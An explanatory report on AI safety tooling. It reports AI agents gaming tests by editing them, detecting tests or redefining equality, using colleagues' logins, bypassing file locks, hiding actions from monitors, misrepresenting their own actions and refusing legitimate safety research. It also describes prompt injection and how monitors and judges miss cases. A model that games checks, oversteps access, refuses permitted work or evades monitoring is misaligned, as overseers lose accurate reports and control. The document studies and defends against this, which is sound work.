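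Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* describes group relative policy optimisation, an algorithm that samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight attempts to repair the route planner are honest and receive a reward of 0.6 because they pass 60% of the tests. The eighth deletes the failing tests and receives 1.0. The average is 0.65, and the cheating attempt is about 2.5 standard deviations above it, so the update makes cheating more likely.

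Because scores are divided by the standard deviation, the size of a gap in reward hardly matters. If seven responses tie and the eighth gets a higher reward, the eighth scores about 2.5 whether the gap is 0.4 or 0.01. Users can turn off this division, and small gaps then have small effects.

### A cost budget for answers

No program can test whether an open-ended answer is good, so developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) argues that a single comparison mixes helpfulness with safety. For example, if someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer.

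Seventy annotators therefore judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violations or financial crime. They then ranked pairs of responses, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

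The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R, which predicts

probability that people prefer response A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

A response whose reward is higher by 1 therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. A cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, except that a higher number means more harm. The rankings don't determine what a cost of 0 means, because adding 5 to every cost would leave them unchanged. A budget needs a fixed scale, so Dai and colleagues also use the safety labels, training the cost model to give harmful responses a cost above 0 and harmless ones a cost below 0.

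The training problem then has the same form as for a robot:

maximise E[R(x, y)]  subject to  E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's response and d is the cost budget. Dai and colleagues first wrote a stricter constraint that required every response to have a cost of at most 0. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible response. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this limit, as in OmniSafe.

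Harmless responses have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones in the average. If 90% of a model's responses have a cost of −4 and 10% have a cost of 10, the average is −2.6. The model meets a budget of 0 even though one response in ten is harmful, but it would fail a budget of −3.

### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that often gave harmful answers, and trained it in three rounds to produce a model called Beaver. In each round they generated responses, collected new labels, trained reward and cost models, and trained the language model. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses. The cost budget was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

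On prompts kept for evaluation, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of those from the third version of Beaver. In human comparisons, Beaver also scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, Beaver would win about 89% and 80% of those comparisons, respectively. The gain in helpfulness makes it unlikely that Beaver became safer simply by refusing everything.

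The human judgements matter because the cost model's versions from the second and third rounds misclassified about 15% of responses, and a language model trained against it may learn to exploit its mistakes. The drop in harmful responses does not depend on the cost model's classifications. However, the drop is relative to a model that had no comparable safety training, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the budget.

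Two other comparisons address that question. In the first, ordinary RLHF with a single preference per pair, using responses from the first round, improved helpfulness but did much less for harmlessness. In the second, Dai and colleagues subtracted the cost from the reward, using seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive multiplier. These results are decent evidence for the method, although GPT-4 rather than people judged the comparisons.

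PKU-Alignment's *Constrained Value-Aligned LLM via Safe RLHF* presents code, also named Beaver, for every stage from initial fine-tuning to evaluation. The team also released trained reward and cost models and a sample of 10,000 labelled items, but researchers have to apply for the full dataset.

### What has followed Beaver

Several later methods replace the constraint on average cost. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires the cost limit to hold with high statistical confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO trains directly on the labelled pairs, without reinforcement learning. The paper's own method, LARA, applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that take images as well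 as text.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares Safe RLHF with a newer method, PbCRL. It reports win rates against the model before reinforcement learning.

| Method | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | −3.03 |

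In this paper, training for helpfulness alone also improved harmlessness. The paper concludes that the two qualities go together in language models, unlike speed and collision avoidance in robots. Dai and colleagues, however, wrote that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. The choice of prompts may explain the difference, since a better answer is usually also safer when the question is about medicines, but not when it is about murder.

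It is also unclear whether the training needs reinforcement learning. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) reports that simpler supervised methods, slightly modified to handle safety labels, often match or outperform reinforcement learning.

Beaver's models are still in use, but its code is no longer actively developed. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the released reward and cost models to train Pythia-70m, which is about a hundredth the size of Beaver. Ecosyste.ms lists 111 commits to the code from four people, 88 of them by Xuehai Pan, and none in the year to April 2026.

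### How far the model may drift

Most RLHF methods, including Safe RLHF, add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It is meant to keep the model from chasing errors in the reward. The training objective becomes

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π, π₀),  where  KL(π, π₀) = sum over y of π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model and β is the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is 0 when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities become more different.

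Suppose the starting model cheats on the route-planning task with probability 0.001. Cheating earns a reward of 1.0, and every honest answer earns 0.6. If p is the new probability of cheating, the objective is

0.6 + 0.4p − β × [p × ln(p / 0.001) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / 0.999)]

Setting the slope with respect to p to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = (0.001 / 0.999) × e^(0.4 / β)

Under the best policy, the odds of cheating equal the starting odds times a factor that depends on the gap in reward between cheating and not cheating and on the weight of the penalty.

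| Penalty weight β | Factor e^(0.4/β) | Share of cheating in the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 54.6 | 5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 74.9% |
| 0 | No limit | 100% |

Halving the weight from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a rare fault into the model's usual behaviour. The average reward also rises from 0.62 to 0.90, so a developer who watches only the reward would see an improvement.

The penalty depends only on how unusual a response is, so it slows the discovery of good solutions as much as bad ones. If the response with starting probability 0.001 were a correct repair, the formula would still limit its probability to 5.2%.

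Repeated training also weakens the drift penalty. In its second round, Safe RLHF measured drift from the first round's model instead of from Alpaca. If the programmers did the same with a penalty weight of 0.1, the share of cheating would rise to 5.2% after one round, 74.9% after two and 99.4% after three. Fresh human labels in each round could prevent this, but only if the annotators noticed the cheating.

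A cost constraint can target cheating directly. If a judge gave each cheating response a cost of 1, a budget of 0.01 would limit cheating to 1% of responses without penalizing unusual but honest repairs. The penalty, however, doesn't require anyone to know about the exploit beforehand. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* includes both the constraint and the penalty in its formulation of the Safe RLHF problem.

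### What TRL supplies and what it leaves to the user

Besides TRL, open frameworks for this kind of training include verl, OpenRLHF and NeMo RL, whose features and defaults may differ.

| Safeguard | What TRL supplies | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Drift penalty | Built into GRPO, but off by default | Choose a weight |
| Cost budget | Only a weighted sum of reward functions | Write the cost function and adjust its weight |
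| Isolated execution | Connections to outside sandboxes | Choose, install and configure one |
| Checks on the grader | Logs of rewards and responses | Test the grader and read the responses |

Hugging Face sets the drift weight to 0 by default, citing studies that found the penalty unnecessary for GRPO. Published recipes also use weights at or near 0. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives 0.001 for training a model to reason in the style of DeepSeek-R1, and its *Paper Index* gives 0 for a variant of GRPO called GSPO. In the route-planning example, a weight of 0.001 would have practically no effect on cheating. The default weight of 0 also turns off the log of how far the model has drifted.

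GRPO can also clip updates, as PPO does, but clipping does not limit how far the model can move in total from the starting model. TRL makes one update per batch of responses by default, and in that case the formula in its documentation simplifies to the version without clipping.

The trainer accepts a list of reward functions and has no separate input for cost. A harmfulness score with a negative weight is a fixed penalty, with the drawbacks described for the delivery robot. A user who wants a budget could put the multiplier inside a custom reward function:

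```python
multiplier, budget, step_size = 0.5, 0.0, 0.01

def reward_with_budget(completions, **kwargs):
    global multiplier
    rewards = helpfulness(completions)    # the user's own judges
    costs = harmfulness(completions)
    excess = sum(costs) / len(costs) - budget
    multiplier = max(0, multiplier + step_size * excess)
    return [r - multiplier * c for r, c in zip(rewards, costs)]
```

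This sketch works for training in a single process. With several processes, each would keep its own multiplier unless the user synchronised them.

Users also write most graders themselves, and the documentation's examples show how easily a grader can go wrong. One example gives a point to any response that puts its reasoning and answer inside the right tags. The pattern it checks for also matches empty tags, so a response with no reasoning or answer still earns the point. Another example trains on a mix of mathematics and coding problems. The dataset labels the coding problems "code", but the reward function meant to score them checks for "coding", so neither reward function ever scores them.

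Hugging Face advises users to run a few episodes by hand before training and check that a capable model scores higher than a random one. This detects an uninformative reward, such as the one with the wrong label, but a grader that passes can still be easy to cheat. A programmer could also submit an empty answer and a deliberate cheat, and confirm that both score 0.

Another piece of advice is to reward the final state rather than the path, so that the model can find its own strategies. In the side-effects gridworld, an agent would then be rewarded for reaching the goal even if it pushed the box into a corner on the way. Similarly, a reward for passing tests doesn't depend on how the model got them to pass, unless the grader also checks that the test files are unchanged.

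### Tasks with no honest solution

Developers can measure how often a model exploits a grader by giving it tasks that it can pass only by cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* from the coding benchmarks LiveCodeBench, which contains short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which contains repairs to real software with many files.

Zhong and colleagues used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong, such as 3 where the correct answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the file contains both the correct test and one that contradicts it. The model is instructed to follow the written task, so any pass counts as cheating and nobody has to judge the model's intentions. For the SWE-bench tasks, they checked that the original correct repair and an empty repair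 both failed the altered tests, and removed any tests that either one passed.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected value, counted how often the test had called a function, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

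Zhong and colleagues then changed the conditions on the conflicting tasks.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt, SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call a person, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call a person, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

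The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The loosest told it to implement the specification "and pass all tests", so a model that cheated to pass was partly following instructions. The results with strict prompts are therefore better evidence of a tendency to cheat. The option to call a person reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1 than in the other two models.

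Allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average pass rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models then solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the ordinary tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, but did not stop the other kinds of cheating.

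These models date from 2025. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven newer agents on machine-learning tasks with tabular data and planted shortcuts that raise the score without solving the problem. The agents could also solve the tasks honestly, which was not possible in ImpossibleBench. It classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, and prompts emphasising valid results lowered this share by only 6.2 percentage points. Agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid.

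*BAITBENCH* calls its result a lower bound on how often agents pursue such shortcuts when they are available. That claim is too strong, because planted shortcuts may be easier to find than those in real work. The tasks also cover only three kinds of exploit. Each model ran in its own coding software, so differences between models are hard to interpret.

Another problem with open tests is that developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) promises to release its tasks and analysis code but keep part of the grader and some test data behind an access agreement. Other tools examine the graders. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) cites BenchJack and BenchGuard, which automatically audit benchmarks for AI agents.

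### Isolating the training environment

A model that learns by trial and error will sometimes run harmful commands, even if only by mistake. In TRL, a tool is an ordinary Python function, which runs with the training program's permissions unless its author sends the work elsewhere. If the tool executes any command the model writes, a wrong command could delete the training data. A sandbox limits the damage. Setting one up generally involves

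- a separate file system that holds only the files for the task;
- no passwords or access keys inside it;
- no network access, or access only to approved addresses;
- limits on running time, memory and the number of programs;
- a fresh copy for every episode.

Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* describes a framework that packages environments as containers, which are lightweight isolated systems, and controls them through `reset` and `step`. TRL can also connect to Harbor, a framework that runs tasks in sandboxes, though Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* describes this connection as experimental. The language model stays in the training program, and only its commands run inside the sandbox. The user can choose a local container or one of several cloud services. TRL passes this choice to Harbor without checking it, so the strength of the isolation depends on the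 chosen option and its settings.

Isolation also has to separate the model from its grader. By default, Harbor runs the grader after the episode in the same sandbox the model used. If the model has replaced a program that the grader relies on, the grader may report a false success. A safer design copies only the model's answer into a fresh sandbox and grades it there.

Small coding mistakes can open other gaps. TRL gives the model every public method of an environment except `reset` as a tool. If a programmer writes a helper method called `read_answer_key` and forgets the underscore that marks it as private, the model can call it. The Harbor connection also copies each task's metadata, which can include the correct answer, into the training dataset by default. TRL passes these data to `reset`, so a custom environment could reveal the answer to the model if it repeats them in the text it returns.

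Starting a new sandbox for each episode takes time. Harbor's connection to TRL starts them one after another, so if each took 5 seconds, a batch of 64 episodes would take more than 5 minutes to start. Cloud services reduce the delay. Reusing sandboxes would also save time, but a model that altered a test in one episode could then benefit from the change in the next.

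## What do open-source tools for testing and guarding AI systems aim to provide?

A hospital that downloads or rents a language model usually has no say in how the developer trained it, but it can still test the model before use and check its inputs and outputs once it is running. Testing tools put a model through prepared situations and measure how often it misbehaves. Guarding tools inspect live requests, answers and commands, and block those that break a policy.

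### How Inspect puts a test together

In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released *Inspect*, a framework for such tests. Each test has three main parts. A dataset lists inputs with their target answers or grading instructions. A solver produces a result for each input, either with a single call to the model or by letting it work as an agent with tools. A scorer compares the result with the target, by matching text or by asking another model. If the model can run commands, the test also specifies a sandbox to run them in.

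Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a model can find faults in the delivery robot's software. Each input describes a fault, and the target is the name of the setting that causes it. The code below omits the import lines and adapts a UK AISI example in which an agent searches a computer for a hidden piece of text.

```python
@task
def find_fault():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("robot_faults.json"),
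        solver=react(
            prompt="Find the setting that causes this fault.",
            tools=[bash()],
            attempts=3,
        ),
        scorer=includes(),
        sandbox="docker",
    )
```

The `react` agent reasons, runs a command, reads the output and repeats, and it has up to three attempts at an answer. The `includes` scorer marks an answer correct if the target text appears anywhere in it. A model that listed every setting in the file would pass, so the hospital would need a stricter scorer or someone to read the answers.

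Inspect users name the model when they start a run, so the same task works for models from different companies. Inspect also comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations. UK AISI says the developers wrote their own sandbox plugins because existing sandboxes could run Python code securely but might not let an agent use files or the internet.

### Cheating in the logs

A score alone does not show how a model reached its answer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs its evaluations in Inspect, searched its old transcripts for cheating but had too many to read by hand. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system that gives three reviewer models the transcript, a list of known kinds of cheating and information about the intended solution. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases with an average of at least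 5. A case that one reviewer rates 9 is therefore not reported if the other two rate it 3 and 1.

Hamin and Edelman, who reported the findings in November 2025, give the share of logs in which cheating led to a successful solution.

| Benchmark | What some models did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Looked up answers on the internet | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
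| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

UK AISI found higher rates of cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, but it counted attempts as well as successes. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The figure for GPT-5.4 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the difference between it and GPT-5.6 Sol may be due to chance.

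An automated monitor labelled these runs. UK AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases of cheating that people had found. The institute treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases, but any remaining false alarms would raise them.

### An auditor and a judge

Someone usually has to prepare the situation for an Inspect task in advance. Petri, which Anthropic built on Inspect and released in October 2025, generates most of the situation during the test. An auditor model interacts with the tested model, called the target, and a judge model scores the transcript (Anthropic, *Petri*, 2025).

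In one of Anthropic's examples, the auditor poses as a hospital administrator who wants an AI system to review a difficult patient case. Among the patient files is a memo revealing that administrators shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments. The target also has access to a monitoring system that it could switch off. The test is whether it does so before recommending a costly treatment. The audit proceeds as follows:

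1. A researcher describes the scenario in a paragraph called a seed instruction.
2. The auditor writes the target's instructions and invents suitable tools and files.
3. When the target opens a file or runs a command, the auditor makes up the result.
4. If the target refuses, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach.
5. The judge picks out relevant quotations, then scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deceiving the user and self-preservation.

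Anthropic's pilot study tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions and found cases of deception, interference with oversight and cooperation with misuse. Some models also tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing, sometimes even when the supposed offence was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. This suggests that they were partly following the conventions of a story.

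A larger run in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seeds. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when questioned. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on how many seeds could provoke a given behaviour.

Anthropic was also grading its own models against competitors'. It has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a joint project with a UK AISI team.

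UK AISI had already used Petri to test whether models would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 in the role of research assistant at an AI company, and confirmed no sabotage by any of them. The Opus 4.5 preview and Sonnet 4.5 often openly refused to help, for example with research meant to make models less likely to preserve themselves. Souly and colleagues caution that their tests could miss a model that sabotages work only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

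Newer models have shown a less dramatic fault, which is doing more than the user asked. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, adapted Petri to study this in coding agents. They ran 100 audits of each of three models in each of three situations. DeepSeek V4 Pro most often used a colleague's login details after its own had failed. GPT-5.6 Terra most often bypassed the protection on a locked file. Kimi K3 most often treated a question, such as why some code was slow, as an instruction to change something.

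On a general scale of overeagerness from 1 to 10, the models averaged only 1.38 to 1.53, and about seven in ten audits scored 1. Despite their similar averages, the models responded differently when Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against bypassing file protection. Two models stopped bypassing it completely, but Kimi K3 sometimes still did.

### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test and behaves better because of it will look safer than it is. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and the Opus 4.5 preview did so in 17.1%.

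Petri 2.0 tries to make models less likely to suspect that they are being tested, using rewritten seeds and a classifier that sends unrealistic auditor messages back for revision. On Claude models, the two together lowered the rate of remarks voicing this suspicion by a median of 47.3%. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic has no firm evidence on how much the changes reduce unspoken suspicion. The changes also made opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. Some models missed them, so a lower rate of unrequested actions did not always mean better behaviour.

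Researchers can also measure realism by showing a judge model one audit and one real session and asking which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the audit. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking by giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The rate of hacking did not change significantly.

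Lim and Neo started each audit partway through a real coding session. In a sample of 90, their audits won 42% of comparisons, compared with 43% for the original sessions they continued and 29% for audits that Petri built from scratch. The sample drew on only ten sessions, but the results suggest that continuing a real session is easier than inventing one.

Improvisation also makes runs hard to repeat. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the auditor invents different data and replies each time, so two runs of the same scenario may differ in more than the detail a researcher wants to study.

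### How far the judges agree with people

Anthropic's most direct comparison of judge models with people comes from Bloom, a companion to Petri that generates many scenarios for a single behaviour. Anthropic labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the labels with scores from 11 judge models. It measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two scorers rank the transcripts in the same order and around 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

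| Judge model | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

The choice of judge therefore matters a great deal. The figure for Opus 4.1 is uncertain because it is based on only 40 transcripts, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.75 to 0.92.

A high rank correlation also doesn't guarantee correct counts. Bloom treats a behaviour as present if the score is at least 7 out of 10. A judge that scored every transcript 2 points higher than people did would rank them in the same order, but would wrongly count the behaviour as present in those that people had scored 5 or 6. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.1's scores matched people's especially well at the extremes of the scale, which makes this error less likely for clear cases.

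Judges can be biased too. In Petri's pilot study, GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did. Petri's developers therefore averaged the ratings of five judges, and they advise users to check a sample of transcripts themselves. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the research organisation RAND for testing judges. The paper lists known weaknesses in judges, such as favouring long answers and changing the verdict when the instructions change slightly.

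In the UK AISI study, the judge flagged a small share of transcripts as sabotage. People reviewed some of these and found only false alarms, usually because the model had given a reasonable justification for imperfect work. When the behaviour is absent or extremely rare, even a good judge produces mostly false alarms. The same problem affects tools that check live traffic.

### Guard models and rule layers

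A guard model checks whether a message breaks a policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early open example from Meta. The software sends the guard the conversation and a list of forbidden categories, and the guard outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the category violated. It can check the user's request before it reaches the assistant, and the assistant's answer before it reaches the user. The original policy had six categories, including violence, weapons and self-harm, but users of the guard can supply their own list.

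Llama Guard had an average precision of 0.945 (1 is perfect) on Meta's own test prompts, but only 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The lower figure is the better guide for a hospital whose patients' messages differ from Meta's test prompts.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) introduced two open models that read a developer's written policy and reason about it before judging content. The hospital could change a rule by editing a paragraph, without collecting new training examples. In OpenAI's main test, which counts an item only if the model judges it correctly under every policy at once, the larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. A model with an independent 86% chance of being right on each of five policies would score only 47%. OpenAI warns that reasoning takes time and computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands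 of labelled examples can be more accurate.

A rule layer controls the conversation around the model. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, present NVIDIA's version, in which developers write rules in a small language called Colang:

```
define user ask about dose
  "How much paracetamol can I take?"

define bot refer to pharmacist
  "Please ask the pharmacist on duty."

define flow
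  user ask about dose
  bot refer to pharmacist
```

The rule is fixed, but the software can still fail to recognise that "Is two tablets too many?" is a question about doses. Other rules can check requests, retrieved documents, tool calls or answers. In Rebedea and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5, applying moderation rules to both requests and answers blocked close to 99% of harmful requests and about 2% of helpful ones. NVIDIA has since reported that running five checks in parallel adds about half a second.

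Agents need further checks because they read material from strangers. A web page or email can contain instructions meant to take over the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, combine three of Meta's tools:

- PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that scans incoming text for attempts to override the agent's instructions. Meta reports that the larger version detects 97.5% of attacks in English with 1% false alarms, and takes about 92 milliseconds. The smaller version detects 88.7% and takes about 19.
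- AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to read the agent's reasoning and check whether it still serves the user's goal.
- CodeShield scans code that the agent writes for security flaws. It found 79% of the insecure code in Meta's test, and 96% of its warnings were correct. Most scans took less than 70 milliseconds.

On a set of simulated office tasks, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without protection. PromptGuard 2 lowered this to 7.5%, and adding AlignmentCheck lowered it to 1.75%. The share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 47.7% to 42.7%.

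### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the hospital's assistant receives 100,000 requests, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A guard model detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged requests are harmful, or about 9%. The general formula is

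share of flags that are correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If 1 request in 10 were harmful, the same guard would be right in about 91% of its flags. A developer who tests on a dataset that is half harmful will therefore get a very flattering picture.

A higher detection rate hardly helps, because even if the guard caught all 100 harmful requests, only 9% of its flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct at 95% detection, the hospital would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to just under 0.1%.

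Another option is to send flagged requests to a second, slower guard. If the second guard had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 90 harmful and 10 harmless requests would still be flagged, so 90% of the final flags would be correct. The system would miss about 10 harmful requests instead of 5. Real guards often misclassify the same messages, so the gain would be smaller. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement internally, in which fast classifiers select content for a slower reasoning model.

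The harm from a false alarm depends on what the guard does next. Asking a nurse for confirmation takes a few seconds, but refusing a request automatically could withhold urgent information. Agents take many steps, so even a low false alarm rate can interrupt many tasks. If a guard checks each of 50 steps in a harmless task, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it will interrupt about 39% of such tasks.

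### A measured error rate is not a proof

A shield's proof covers every situation in its model of the corridor, including ones that never came up in testing. Nobody has a comparable model of everything patients might type, or a formal definition of a harmful answer, so a guard model's reliability can only be estimated from its error rates on a sample.

Those rates apply to messages that resemble the sample. Unlike a hazard such as a wet floor, an attacker can look for weaknesses in the system and keep rewording a request, so the detection rate in use may be much lower than in the test.

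An agent can have both kinds of protection. If the hospital's assistant can send the robot on errands, a guard model can check for suspicious requests, while a separate program rejects any route through the staircase zone. The program rejects these routes however persuasive the request is, as long as the map marks the zone correctly and the robot cannot receive commands any other way.

### Gaps that developers and researchers have named

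In November 2024, more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists at the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety mapped the available open tools and looked for gaps. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report the results in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. They found few tests for languages other than English or for systems that handle images and sound. They also found that agents had limited defences against prompt injection and multi-step attacks, and that the people most affected by AI harms had few ways to influence the tools.

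LlamaFirewall and gpt-oss-safeguard appeared after the meeting and address parts of this list. LlamaFirewall adds defences for agents, though its main results come from simulated tasks and its smaller classifier is weaker outside English. gpt-oss-safeguard lets a community write its own definition of harm, but someone still has to give that community a say in the policy.

Later work identifies further gaps in testing. Anthropic says that making evaluations realistic remains an open challenge, even after the changes in Petri 2.0. CAISI found that its reviewer models detected unintended solutions more reliably when they were given the intended ones, so it asks benchmark developers to supply these in a standard format. It suggests sharing them only on request, because published solutions could end up in future models' training data.

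## Which safeguards have developers adopted in practice?

AI companies, factories and hospitals rarely publish the code they run, so finding out who uses a safeguard is harder than testing one. Most of what outsiders know comes from documents that developers wrote about their own systems.

### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a supplier's robot stops before the staircase. An independent engineer could drive the robot towards the stairs. The supplier could publish a test report with speeds and stopping distances, or simply state that the robot has a limit. A researcher could read 30 suppliers' brochures and count how many mention such a limit.

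The engineer's inspection is the best evidence because it can reveal faults that the supplier missed or did not mention. A technical report is the next best, since readers can check its figures and methods. A bare statement may be true but omit important information. The survey covers the most suppliers, but each entry is only as reliable as the brochure it is based on.

In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, inspected OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.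 The review is therefore strong evidence that the monitoring existed and had gaps, but weaker evidence of how well it works now.

Company statements can leave out important events. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. A company's admissions of failure deserve more weight than its self-praise, since it has little reason to invent them. For example, Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments.

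Anthropic writes that testing by two government bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, "materially improved the security of our systems". This is the company's own account of the testing, and it chose what to say.

### Limits on a cooling system

Google has used a learned controller with stated limits to cool its data centres. An early version only recommended settings, which operators applied by hand. In 2018, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind described a successor that controlled the cooling equipment directly. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, used neural networks to predict how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the best settings that met a list of safety constraints.

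The 2018 account describes three kinds of safeguard:

- A learned safeguard discarded actions when the system had low confidence in its own prediction.
- Hand-written limits applied twice. The central program checked each action against the operators' list, and the local control system checked it again against its own.
- Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the equipment then returned to conventional rules.

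The second check mattered most if the neural network or the central program went wrong. If the program set the water temperature above the local limit, the local controller could reject the instruction regardless of how the program had chosen it. Unlike a shield, which needs a model of the environment, this check needed only limits that Google's engineers already knew from running the buildings.

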